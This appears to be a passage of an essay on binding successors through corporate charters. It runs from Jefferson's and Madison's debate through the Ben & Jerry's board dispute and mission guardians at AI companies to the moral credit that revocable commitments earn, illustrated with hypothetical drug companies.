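The two men disagreed about whether a power of repeal answers the objection. Paine thought it did, because a law that the living could repeal, but don't, has their consent. Jefferson had already rejected this argument, writing that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent". He preferred laws that expire, because factions, bribery and private interests can prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. By Paine's reasoning, successors have no complaint about a mission clause that they could delete by an ordinary vote, but by Jefferson's they may have one if the vote is hard to win.

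Madison answered in 1790 that the living inherit what earlier generations built as well as the land. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his argument that people who benefit from this work owe a debt for it, which they can settle only by carrying out the builders' wishes. He also feared that constitutions with an expiry date would bring regular periods of chaos, and thought that people consent to existing laws if they don't object. According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, most later commentators have agreed with Madison that the nineteen-year rule was impractical.

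Madison's reply works better for companies than for countries. Stockholders who buy into a company with a public mission may benefit from the recruits and goodwill the mission attracted, and the price they paid took the mission into account. Unlike people born under a constitution, they chose to buy their shares and can sell them.

### Rules that bind and rules that enable

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, argued in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that Jefferson and Paine were wrong to see every inherited rule as a restraint. Rules of grammar do not stop people from saying what they want, and without them nobody could say much. In the same way, fixed rules about elections and free speech give later generations the means to govern themselves and correct their mistakes. By this reasoning, founders help their successors decide well if they require the company to give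 safety information to an independent body, but they make the decision for their successors if they permanently ban the release of a certain kind of product.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) to treating constitutions as a kind of self-binding. He imagined Bridget, who is torn between two religious outlooks. One night she settles on her faith, gives a friend the key to her theological library and asks her never to return it. Later, Bridget has serious doubts and wants the books. If the friend refuses, she is taking sides between two views that Bridget held with equal sincerity, rather than protecting her from a weakness, as she would be if she withheld car keys from a drunk.

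Waldron thought most disputes about rights were like Bridget's. He added that a court applying a constitution is unlike the rope that held Ulysses, because judges have to interpret the rules and can disagree. The same is true of trustees who have to decide what "the long-term benefit of humanity" requires.

Elster came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try only to bind others. Corporate founders often fit that description. They can usually change a new charter while they hold most of the votes, so its restrictions have little force until they have sold shares or left. Founders who want credit for binding themselves need a restraint that applies while they are still in charge.

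### How the law loosens the dead hand

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the seventeenth century to stop landowners from controlling their estates forever. In its classic form, a gift is valid only if the recipient's right to it must arise, if it ever does, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A landowner could therefore control his property only for the lifetimes of people he knew and the childhood of the next generation.

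Many American states have since relaxed the rule. Delaware abolished it in 1995 for trusts that hold shares and other personal property, so a trust there can hold a company's special voting shares indefinitely.

Charities have always been allowed to last for ever, but if a charity's purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, a court may substitute a similar one under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Trustees cannot get a change just because they have thought of a better use for the money. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left a fortune to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. When the trustees asked to spend some of it on poorer counties nearby, a court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin.

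Company law is less permissive when directors try to bind later directors. A poison pill makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive by letting stockholders other than the bidder buy new shares at a discount. Bidders usually respond by trying to get new directors elected who will cancel the pill. In the 1990s some boards adopted "dead hand" pills, which only the existing directors or their chosen successors could cancel.

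In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a challenge to a "dead-hand" poison pill, a takeover defense that only the directors who adopted it or their chosen successors could cancel. Later that year, in *Quickturn v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a milder version that would have stopped a new board from cancelling the pill for six months. It held that a board cannot take away its successors' power to run the company unless the charter says so. Delaware lets stockholders bind future boards through the charter, which they can amend, but its courts are suspicious of directors who do so on their own.

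### When should founders' votes expire?

Many founders sell shares to the public but keep control through special shares with extra votes. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that this control should end after a fixed time, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other stockholders vote to extend it. A founder's vision may be very valuable when the company lists, but founders age and industries change. One of their examples was Sumner Redstone, who in his nineties still controlled about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom while people argued in court over his mental capacity.

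Founders may not give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a $10 billion company, and ending her control would make it worth $12 billion. Her shares would gain $100 million. If she values being in charge at $300 million, she will keep control, even though this costs the other stockholders $1.9 billion.

Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had perpetual control traded at a significant discount to those where it expired. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed date for ending control is arbitrary, and that a founder who is about to lose it may act badly.

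Share prices cannot settle the question for a company with a mission, because a discount may mean either that the founder is managing badly or that she is giving up profit for the mission as promised. Anthropic's founders are allowed, but not required, to give up their controlling share ten years after the listing, so that arrangement doesn't address Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry.

### Danish foundations that own companies

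Denmark has long experience with perpetual control. J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. These industrial foundations have no owners. Their boards generally choose their own successors, and outside investors cannot vote them out.

Steen Thomsen's comparisons of large Danish companies, including one with Caspar Rose in 2004, found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, though most theories of corporate governance predict that companies run like this should do badly. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that they borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Supporters often quote this research as showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about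 10% of other companies.

Some of that gap probably comes from selection, because the companies founders give to foundations tend to be successful already. But the evidence still counts against the idea that businesses need owners who can dismiss the people in charge.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred of these companies and found that they performed better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. They suggest that distance lets a foundation's board judge managers as an owner would. OpenAI, by contrast, has filled both of its boards with mostly the same people.

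Successors at Danish foundations can also change the founder's charter, but they generally need a public authority's consent. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares. In 2007 it got official permission to go down to a quarter, as long as it kept most of the votes, and Carlsberg could then raise money for a large acquisition.

These foundations have rarely had to choose between their purposes and profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation supports medical research and other good causes with money from the company, so it wants the company to prosper. Investors want the same. The Danish record therefore shows that self-appointed guardians can look after a business for a century, but it tells us much less about guardians who may have to stop a business from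 doing something profitable.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter found only three examples of such guardians among companies with outside investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The oldest example dates from 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and agreed to a board of eleven. Unilever chose two directors. The other nine were independent directors who elected one another, and nobody could remove them unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it.

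The independent directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark they reasonably thought inconsistent with it. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

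In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, saying that selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. It also said the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had inserted that statement against the board's wishes, and the directors publicly disowned it.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever the next month and again in 2024.

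Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period in 2021, while Gioino reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time and rising commodity prices were reducing its margins. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

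Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's board, which removed its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, leaving only two, both with links to the parent company.

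In August a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the merger agreement did not give the directors a right to sue on the company's behalf over who sits on its board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

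Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper and part of an attempt to undermine the mission. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. According to ESG Dive, the new directors have worked on civil rights, free speech and economic equity, so they may well care about the mission, though they also know how their predecessors left.

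An article in Fortune (2026) defends the experiment, crediting the company with helping to restore voting rights to more than 1.5 million people in Florida and with giving over $70 million to community groups through its foundation. Many other campaigners worked on voting rights in Florida, so the company's share of the credit is uncertain. But a fair assessment of the experiment still has to consider the twenty quieter years as well as the fight over Israel.

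### Do guardians behave better if investors can remove them?

Mission guardians are usually criticized for doing too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can write an incentive scheme for "benefiting humanity", and guardians who answer to no one can pursue their own idea of it however much investors lose. Guardians have a reason to be careful if a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They expect few companies to appoint guardians without one.

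Each of the three cases fits this argument less well than it first appears.

At Ben & Jerry's, the mission failed because the directors had too little power. They could announce that the licence would end, but Unilever could give the licensee what he needed anyway. If the directors had been as free to override Unilever as the argument supposes, the shops would have stopped selling the ice cream. Unilever's investors might then have lost even more. The case therefore supports the warning to investors, but it gives little support to the claim that unaccountable guardians defeat their own purposes.

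OpenAI's directors in 2023 were protected from investors, but a staff revolt forced most of them out within days. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may not have been acting for the mission. Anthropic has had no such crisis, but there is no known occasion when its trustees wanted to do something that investors would have hated. Fried and Reiter list other possible explanations for the lack of a crisis, including the company's youth and the particular people in charge.

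Three cases could not establish the claim even if they all fitted it. The reasoning behind it is still sensible, since people who can lose their positions tend to be more careful. But they may be careful about the wrong thing, such as keeping investors' approval. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off." Critics of such guardians complain of much the same thing.

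Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They answer that most investors would not use it if humanity were in danger, or would at least fear the public's reaction. That may be true when the danger is obvious, but a small chance of an enormous loss that falls mainly on other people is a harder case. Suppose releasing a model early would earn stockholders $100 billion but carries a 2% chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, twice the gain. If stockholders would bear only 5% of that harm, their expected loss is $10 billion, which leaves them an expected net gain of $90 billion.

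Removable guardians may still resist. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published its trust agreement, and treated the size of the supermajority as unknown. The 85% threshold makes the trustees hard to dismiss, and they could delay a release for months while their opponents organised. A guardian whom a bare majority could dismiss at once would have neither advantage. Removable guardians can therefore be useful, but only if removal is slow and requires the agreement of many people, not all of whom would profit from it.

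### The dead hand at an AI company

Successors at an AI company will probably know much more about the dangers than its founders did. In one small example, Anthropic's teams found from experience that the company's first testing schedule was counterproductive. Fixed technical rules are likely to age worst, so the case for letting successors change them is very strong.

But successors may also face the temptation the founders foresaw, and they can find it hard to distinguish from new knowledge. A board that decides a safety rule is unnecessary, when dropping the rule would double the company's value, may be right, but that incentive means no one should take its word for it.

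Fried told Gioino that people designing a company's governance should imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as those now in charge. He was talking about future guardians, but his warning applies equally to future stockholders and chief executives, who will inherit whatever powers the founders leave them. Founders who leave decisions to them instead of to guardians are still trusting unknown people.

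Jefferson's principle also limits the living, because a person with a usufruct may use an orchard but must not cut it down. A company that releases a technology nobody can recall binds everyone who comes later more tightly than any charter could. The dead-hand objection is therefore as good a reason to stop successors from taking irreversible risks as it is to let them change their minds about precautions.

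Most of the people exposed to those risks did not write the charter and cannot vote to amend it. Jefferson and Madison, by contrast, were arguing about a nation whose later generations would at least govern themselves. Stockholders have a good claim to decide how much of their own money to give up for a mission, but not how much danger to impose on other people.

### Expiry dates, delays and outside consent

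Founders don't have to choose between a permanent lock and one that their successors can undo at will. They have at least three intermediate options:

| | How it might work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The lock ends after 15 years unless a vote renews it | An obsolete mission doesn't linger | Opponents need only wait |
| Delay | A vote to drop the mission takes effect a year later | Outsiders have time to respond | A determined majority still wins |
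| Outside consent | An independent body must agree to any change | Someone without a stake judges the reasons | The body may be captured or have its own motives |

Expiry dates suit founders' voting shares better than they suit missions. When a founder's control expires, it passes to the other stockholders, who were losing money under it, but when a mission lock expires, the people it protected get nothing. If stockholders vote on renewal, as Bebchuk and Kastiel propose for founders' shares, many of them would gain by letting the lock lapse. The lock might also expire in the middle of a race between AI companies, when it mattered most. A compulsory public review every ten years would keep some of the benefit of an expiry date without ending the lock automatically.

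Delay is the least objectionable form of binding from Jefferson's point of view, because the living can always do what they want eventually. Like Schelling's waiting periods, it protects against panic or a sudden takeover offer but not against lasting commercial pressure.

Outside consent is the only one of the three that can stop a lasting majority, and the closest to cy-près and the Danish system. It works only if the outsider refuses for the right reasons. In 2002 the trustees who control the Hershey chocolate company on behalf of a school for needy children planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because a sale might harm the town of Hershey, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion and left the school worse off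 too.

For an AI company, a combination looks better than any of these alone. Directors could change testing schedules and technical thresholds by an ordinary vote after publishing their reasons. To weaken the mission, they would need the consent of a body that gains nothing from the change, and would then have to give a year's public notice. The charter should also protect that body's membership, because Magnum rewrote its eligibility rules to remove directors it could not dismiss.

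## How much moral credit does a revocable commitment earn?

If an independent guardian stops directors from dropping a mission, the public is safer, but the directors have done nothing praiseworthy. The founders who gave the guardian that power may deserve some credit, even if they left a way to take it back.

Suppose the founders of a drug company write into its charter that it will publish the result of every trial, including the failures. Stockholders can repeal the clause by a vote. There are four plausible views of how much credit the founders deserve for adopting it:

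1. None, because people who keep the power to cancel a commitment have given up nothing.
2. Credit for sincerity, which depends on whether they meant it at the time.
3. Credit for effect, which depends on how much harm the clause later prevents.
4. Credit for the risk they accepted, which grows with how far they could foresee that the clause would limit their own freedom.

### Have the founders given up anything?

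The case for giving no credit applies the release argument to praise as well as duty. If the founders can delete the clause whenever it becomes inconvenient, they have promised to publish bad results only as long as they feel like it. Similarly, a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party but keeps a spare set in his pocket has not made it any harder for himself to drive home drunk.

However, founders are like the man with the spare keys only if they can repeal the clause alone, immediately and unnoticed. Founders who need someone else's consent, have to wait, or would be noticed have given up at least some freedom.

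Praise depends on motive as well as sacrifice. Someone who returns a dropped wallet because its owner will need it has acted well, even if it took ten seconds. Founders who adopt the clause because patients need the information have also acted well. They may not deserve much praise, but they deserve more than founders who adopt the same clause to impress a regulator.

### What it takes to mean it

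The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, separates how good an action is from how much praise a person deserves for it. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant recommended it. The donations do equal good, but only the compassionate donor deserves much praise. Kant gave the example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable.

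Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits similarly argues that the reasons that move a person must match the reasons that justify the action. On these views, the drug company's founders earn credit if they want doctors to know which drugs are dangerous, but not if they only want faster approvals.

People's actual reasons can be better or worse than the ones they state. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and therefore wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he could not have put it that way. A chief executive who says she cares only about profit, but can't bring herself to hide a fatal side effect, may deserve credit for a similar reason.

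Wanting to do right is also not enough if someone is badly wrong about what is right. A founder might sincerely believe that whatever makes his company bigger is good for humanity. If he keeps a public mission because it helps the company grow, any good the mission does is accidental.

The main weakness of giving credit for sincerity is that people can be sincere about something without caring about it much. Flaubert's Madame Bovary throws herself into charity after an illness and loses interest when her next lover appears. Arpaly also compares someone who helps others even while severely depressed, someone who helps only when life is going well, and someone who donates on a whim because her credit card is near the bed. All three may have good motives, but the first deserves the most praise because her concern is the deepest.

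Founders who adopt a clause in a burst of enthusiasm may resemble the donor with the credit card. People who care deeply about something usually try to protect it. If the founders leave the clause so weak that any buyer could delete it, they may have been sincere, but they probably didn't care enough to think about what would happen after a sale.

### Credit for results

Suppose two drug companies adopt identical clauses for the same reasons. One discovers that its heart drug is dangerous and publishes the result, which saves 300 patients from injury. The other company's drugs are all safe, so its clause never makes a difference. If credit depends on harm prevented, the first company's founders deserve a great deal and the second company's deserve none, even though neither group controlled whether its drugs were safe.

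This is a case of moral luck, in which people are open to praise or blame for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel showed that everyday judgments are full of such cases, even though most people accept that they should judge others only for what they control. For example, we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer who missed only because the target tripped.

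Nagel identified four kinds of luck, and each can affect how a company looks:

| Kind of luck | What depends on it | At a drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How things turn out | Whether a trial reveals a danger |
| Circumstantial | The situations people face | Whether anyone offers the founders money to hide it |
| Constitutive | What people are like | Whether the founders are cautious by nature |
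| Causal | The earlier events that determine what people do | Everything that led them to adopt the clause |

If luck of every kind cancelled praise, nobody would deserve any, which is why Nagel doubted the problem has a solution. Michael Zimmerman offers a partial solution by distinguishing between how much someone is responsible for and how much praise or blame they deserve. On this view, founders whose clause saved 300 patients are responsible for a better outcome than founders whose clause was never needed, but both deserve equal praise.

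That seems right about results. Zimmerman goes further and would judge people who never faced a temptation by what they would have done if they had. This is harder to accept, and outsiders can't apply it to a company. Directors who have spent their careers in a comfortable market might well take a large bribe if offered one, but it seems harsh to blame them as much as directors who actually took one.

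In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, people who saw two scenarios that differed only in outcome tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one scenario judged the agent more harshly when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. Someone who reads about a disaster at one company is in much the same position as the second group. They would judge the company more fairly if they could also see one with the same rules but better luck.

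Patients should still care most about how much harm the clause prevented. But that measures how useful the clause was, and founders deserve praise for preventing harm only to the extent that they could foresee doing so and acted for that reason.

### Credit for the risk accepted

Basing credit on the risk the founders accepted avoids most of this luck, because it depends on what they could foresee when they adopted the clause. A rough measure is:

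expected sacrifice = chance of wanting to hide a result × chance that the clause prevents it × what publishing would cost

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the founders will one day want to hide a result whose publication would cost them $500 million. If they can repeal the clause themselves after a short delay, the clause might have a 5% chance of stopping them, so their expected sacrifice is $5 million. If an independent patients' group has to consent to any repeal, the chance might be 80%, and the expected sacrifice is $80 million. Both commitments are revocable, but the founders' expected sacrifice is sixteen times as large under the second.

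Under this formula, the most honest founders oddly seem to deserve the least credit, because they would never want to hide a result and so their expected sacrifice is zero. It makes more sense to measure the freedom they gave up, whether or not they would have used it. An honest founder who hands over a veto can no longer act on a change of mind, and she can't be certain that she will never have one.

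Founders also need to accept the risk for the right reasons. If they risk $80 million because they expect $100 million of goodwill in return, they are making an investment, like Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. Neither sincerity nor risk is enough alone. Founders deserve the most credit for adopting a commitment when they give up a lot of freedom for the sake of the people it is meant to protect. When they have that motive, the size of the risk shows how much they care.

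Observers don't always reward people for binding themselves. Ariella Kristal and colleagues found that people hesitate to use commitment strategies, especially in public, even though they recognise the benefits (reported in Medical Xpress, 2024). The researchers think that when someone relies on such a strategy instead of willpower, others infer that the person has failed before, which can look like a lack of integrity.

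A company that asks outsiders to restrain it could seem to lack willpower, as a dieter who asks for the same help might. But founders have a reason that a dieter doesn't, because other people will eventually run the company. Binding those people implies nothing about the founders' own willpower. It also earns the founders less credit for taking a risk, since they are mostly giving up other people's freedom.

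### Four drug companies

The four views agree about some companies and disagree sharply about others. Suppose four drug companies adopt the publication clause:

- **Sincere and kept.** The founders want doctors to know the truth. Repeal needs a public vote, which they never seek, and they publish a failed trial that costs them $200 million in sales.
- **Sincere and loosened.** These founders also mean it and also need a public vote to change the clause. Five years later, rivals are hiding bad results and taking their customers, so they win a vote to publish only results that the board considers important.
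- **Insincere but kept.** The founders want to please regulators. They give a patients' group a veto, expecting to buy its consent later, but the group refuses and the company has to publish everything.
- **Insincere and dropped.** The founders want the same favours, but they keep all the votes and delete the clause a week before the first bad result is due.

The table shows how much credit the founders would get on each view.

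| | No credit | Sincerity | Effect | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and kept | None | Full | 300 patients protected | Moderate |
| Sincere and loosened | None | Full | 100 patients protected | Moderate |
| Insincere but kept | None | None | 300 patients protected | High |
| Insincere and dropped | None | None | Nobody protected | Almost none |

On the no-credit view, all four groups of founders are alike when they adopt the clause, because none of them earns credit for it. Someone who holds this view could still praise the first group later for publishing the failed trial, but would miss a real difference between that group and the founders who planned to cheat from the start.

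The founders who loosened their clause are harder to judge. Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *A Theory of Hypocrisy* (2015) that most people aim to be about as good as their neighbours. When they see others profiting from something they think is wrong, they want to profit too, even if their moral opinions are sincere. Perhaps these founders always meant to publish everything only as long as their rivals weren't profiting by hiding things. They deserve some credit, but less than founders whose concern survived the same pressure.

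The insincere founders with the patients' group rank first on risk and tie for first on effect. But they gave away the veto because they thought they could buy it back, and they never cared about the patients it protected. They should have foreseen that the group might refuse to sell, but they deserve no praise for a sacrifice they failed to foresee. A patient choosing between two companies' pills should still prefer the company with the veto, even though the sincere founders who loosened their clause deserve more admiration.

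### Does abandoning a commitment cancel the credit for making it?

If credit depends on how much the founders cared when they made the commitment, their later actions can't change how much credit they deserved, only what other people know about it. Arpaly treats the passage of time as an imperfect test of how deep a concern is. A teacher who has just come to care deeply about his students deserves as much praise as one who has cared for decades, although it makes sense to wait and see whether the change lasts. Conversely, a fair-weather friend can seem loyal for years if no hardship tests the friendship.

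How much directors reveal about their moral concern by abandoning a commitment therefore depends on the pressure they were under. Arpaly argues that people are less to blame for not doing something if it would have taken an unusual amount of moral concern to do it. Directors who drop the publication clause after ten years to save the company from bankruptcy may have cared a good deal, but those who drop it in the first year for a slightly higher profit probably never cared much, and the people who praised them were probably mistaken.

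A company that abandons a commitment may already have recruited staff or won favours because people believed in it. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) argues that people condemn inconsistency as hypocrisy when they see it as claiming an unearned moral benefit. Founders who drop a promise they once meant can fairly say they meant it, but they can't fairly keep using it to attract recruits.

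### Can a company be sincere?

The examples so far concern the sincerity of founders. Companies also make promises in their own name, and philosophers disagree about whether a company can mean what it promises. Peter French argued in *Corporate Moral Agency* that companies should count as "full-fledged moral persons". In his account, a company's internal structure sets out who decides what and which decisions count as the company's own. When directors vote under those rules, French held, the company acts for its own reasons, which may differ from each director's private ones.

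Christian List and Philip Pettit support this with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree that the company should keep the publication clause only if hidden results still endanger patients and the clause prevents that danger.

| | Do hidden results endanger patients? | Does the clause prevent that? | Keep the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
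| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the clause, they drop it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two reasons instead and follow the result, they keep it. List and Pettit conclude that an organisation that reasons consistently in this way can hold views that are not simply those of its members.

Sceptics give credit and blame only to individuals. Manuel Velasquez argued that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originates it in their own body, and a company has no body. Others accept that a small group such as a board might act as a single agent but doubt that a whole company can. Some add that blaming a company achieves nothing that blaming the people inside it wouldn't.

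That last claim seems too strong. In the voting example, each director may have answered both questions honestly and carefully, so if the company does harm as a result, the fault may lie in its procedure. Still, a voting procedure has no feelings about the commitment it produces, so it is odd to call the company sincere in the way a person is.

Arpaly's signs of moral concern suggest a way to judge companies without settling this dispute. People who care about something tend to have feelings about it, notice things that bear on it, and keep acting on it when that is difficult. Companies presumably lack the feelings, but they can notice and persist. A drug company can look for side effects it would rather not find, and keep publishing its findings when sales fall. If it pays bonuses only for sales, it may do neither, however much its directors privately care about patients.

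### When the founders leave

Suppose the founders who meant their promise retire, and ten years later a new board persuades stockholders to repeal the clause. The repeal may show that the founders were careless, but it doesn't show that they were insincere, because other people made the decision. The founders could foresee that they would one day leave, so they deserve less credit if they made the clause depend on their staying.

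New directors who repeal a promise made by the company's founders aren't hypocrites just because they disagree with people they may never have met. But if they used the promise in job advertisements until the week they repealed it, they claimed a benefit they hadn't earned.

The dispute about corporate agency matters most here. If a company is an agent, the same agent made the promise and revoked it. If only individuals are agents, the founders kept the promise and the new directors never made one, so it seems nobody broke a promise. Patients who joined trials because the company promised to publish the results would find that hard to accept. The best answer from sceptics about corporate agency is that people who take charge of a company also take on responsibility for the expectations it has created.

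Blameless founders may still have something to make up for. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and perhaps to want to compensate the family. Williams called this agent-regret. Founders who encouraged people to rely on a promise have a similar reason to speak out or help when their successors break it.

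### When is revocation justified?

A company may need to change its commitment to publish trial results because the facts have changed or because the change would serve its mission. A new privacy law might forbid it to publish small trials in which readers could identify the patients. Or, if a 30-day deadline for publishing leads to serious mistakes, a 90-day deadline would serve doctors better. Founders who cared about patients would want both changes, so making them isn't a sign of bad faith.

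It is harder to judge directors who say they must abandon the commitment now to do more good later. They might hide a bad result to keep the company alive until it can finish a cure for cancer. Williams discussed a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art, and suggested that only success could justify the choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams's argument seems to fail. The argument would be dangerous for a company to use, because directors could promise a future success to excuse almost anything. A cure that nobody could have predicted wouldn't show that they were right to gamble with patients who hadn't agreed to the risk.

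Kyle Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, points out that a genuine change of mind is not hypocrisy. He also discusses people who sincerely accept a rule but wrongly make an exception for themselves. A company that urges its whole industry to meet a standard it no longer promises to meet alone, as Anthropic did in 2026, invites the criticism that it is making such an exception. It has a good answer if meeting the standard alone would achieve little, but it is poorly placed to judge whether that is true.

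Directors usually know most about whether a commitment still works, but they may profit from ending it. The people it protects have the most to lose, though they may oppose even sensible changes. So directors can reasonably make minor technical changes, but a well-informed outsider with nothing to gain should decide on any change that would put other people in greater danger.

### Why people distrust a change of mind

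Even a justified revocation is likely to look bad. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt ran 15 studies in which people read about leaders who changed their position on an issue such as the death penalty. In 11 of the studies, participants judged leaders who had originally taken a moral stand significantly more hypocritical than those who had given practical reasons. This was usually true even of people who agreed with the new position. The researchers found the same pattern for business leaders. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring at first but "end up looking worse if they change their minds".

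Fritz doubts that these results show how people would respond in real life. The participants read short statements by leaders they didn't know. They weren't told what the leader stood to gain or whether the leader often changed position. People normally use those clues to tell a real change of mind from an opportunistic one.

In *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, Jeffers and Schaefer give a good reason to be hard on hypocrites. They argue that blame, much like a penalty for dropping a mission, hurts insincere people more than sincere ones, which makes people's stated principles easier to believe.

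The same reasoning favours companies that are open about how they can get out of their commitments. Jeffers and Schaefer cite experiments on "honest hypocrites", who endorsed a standard but admitted that they sometimes broke it. People judged them no worse than those who broke the standard without endorsing it. A drug company that prominently says its stockholders can repeal the publication clause will get less trust at the start but deserve less blame if they repeal it.

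### Four tests of good faith

These arguments suggest four tests for a company that revokes a commitment.

A revocable commitment earns more credit when the company stated the grounds for changing it in advance. If the original clause allows changes when publication would identify patients, a company that later relies on that exception isn't inventing an excuse. Directors deserve much more suspicion if they claim a new exception in the same month they receive a bad result.

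**Did the company give notice?** Patients can leave a trial and doctors can look for other evidence only if they know about the change before it takes effect.

The credit depends partly on whether the people affected got a real hearing, meaning one held before the directors made up their minds and in which somebody answered the objections. On Scanlon's account of promising, those people may deserve more than a hearing, because a hearing does not release the company from its commitment, while their consent could.

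**Did the people who decided gain nothing?** Few companies can pass this test, since stockholders, and usually directors, profit when the company does. A company could come close by giving up the gain. If narrowing the clause would add $40 million to profits, the company could pay that sum into a fund for injured patients. Directors who still want the change are more likely to believe in it.

Passing all four tests is evidence that the directors acted in good faith, but they could still be wrong. A company may also fail a test for a good reason. If publishing a result would help someone make a poison, the directors shouldn't wait a year to change the clause. They could suspend it immediately and let an outside body review the decision afterwards.

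### Passing the tests for show

A cynical company could learn to pass these tests. Effron and colleagues cite a study in which shareholders rewarded companies for saying they would adopt governance reforms, whether or not the companies did so. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that people who want to seem less hypocritical portray themselves as willing to change their minds when given rational arguments, so that a later reversal will be less surprising.

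A company might seem less hypocritical for reversing a commitment if people expect that it could. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* reports an experiment in which people read about a fictional culture whose moral beliefs changed all the time. They judged a member of that culture less hypocritical for going against a belief he had stated. A company could exploit this by stating exit grounds as vague as those in some treaties, which would make every reversal less surprising without ruling any out.

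According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, there was some evidence that leaders who changed their minds seemed more courageous, though no less hypocritical, if they blamed outside circumstances or described an experience that had transformed them. Directors who revoke a commitment and blame their competitors may get a similar benefit, whether or not they are telling the truth.

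Giving notice and giving up the gain are harder to fake because they help people regardless of the company's motives. A year's notice gives patients a year to prepare even if the directors resent giving it, and an injured patient can spend $1,000 from the fund whether or not the company is sorry. Directors who do these things only to protect their reputation earn little praise, but they help patients more than a sincere apology would.

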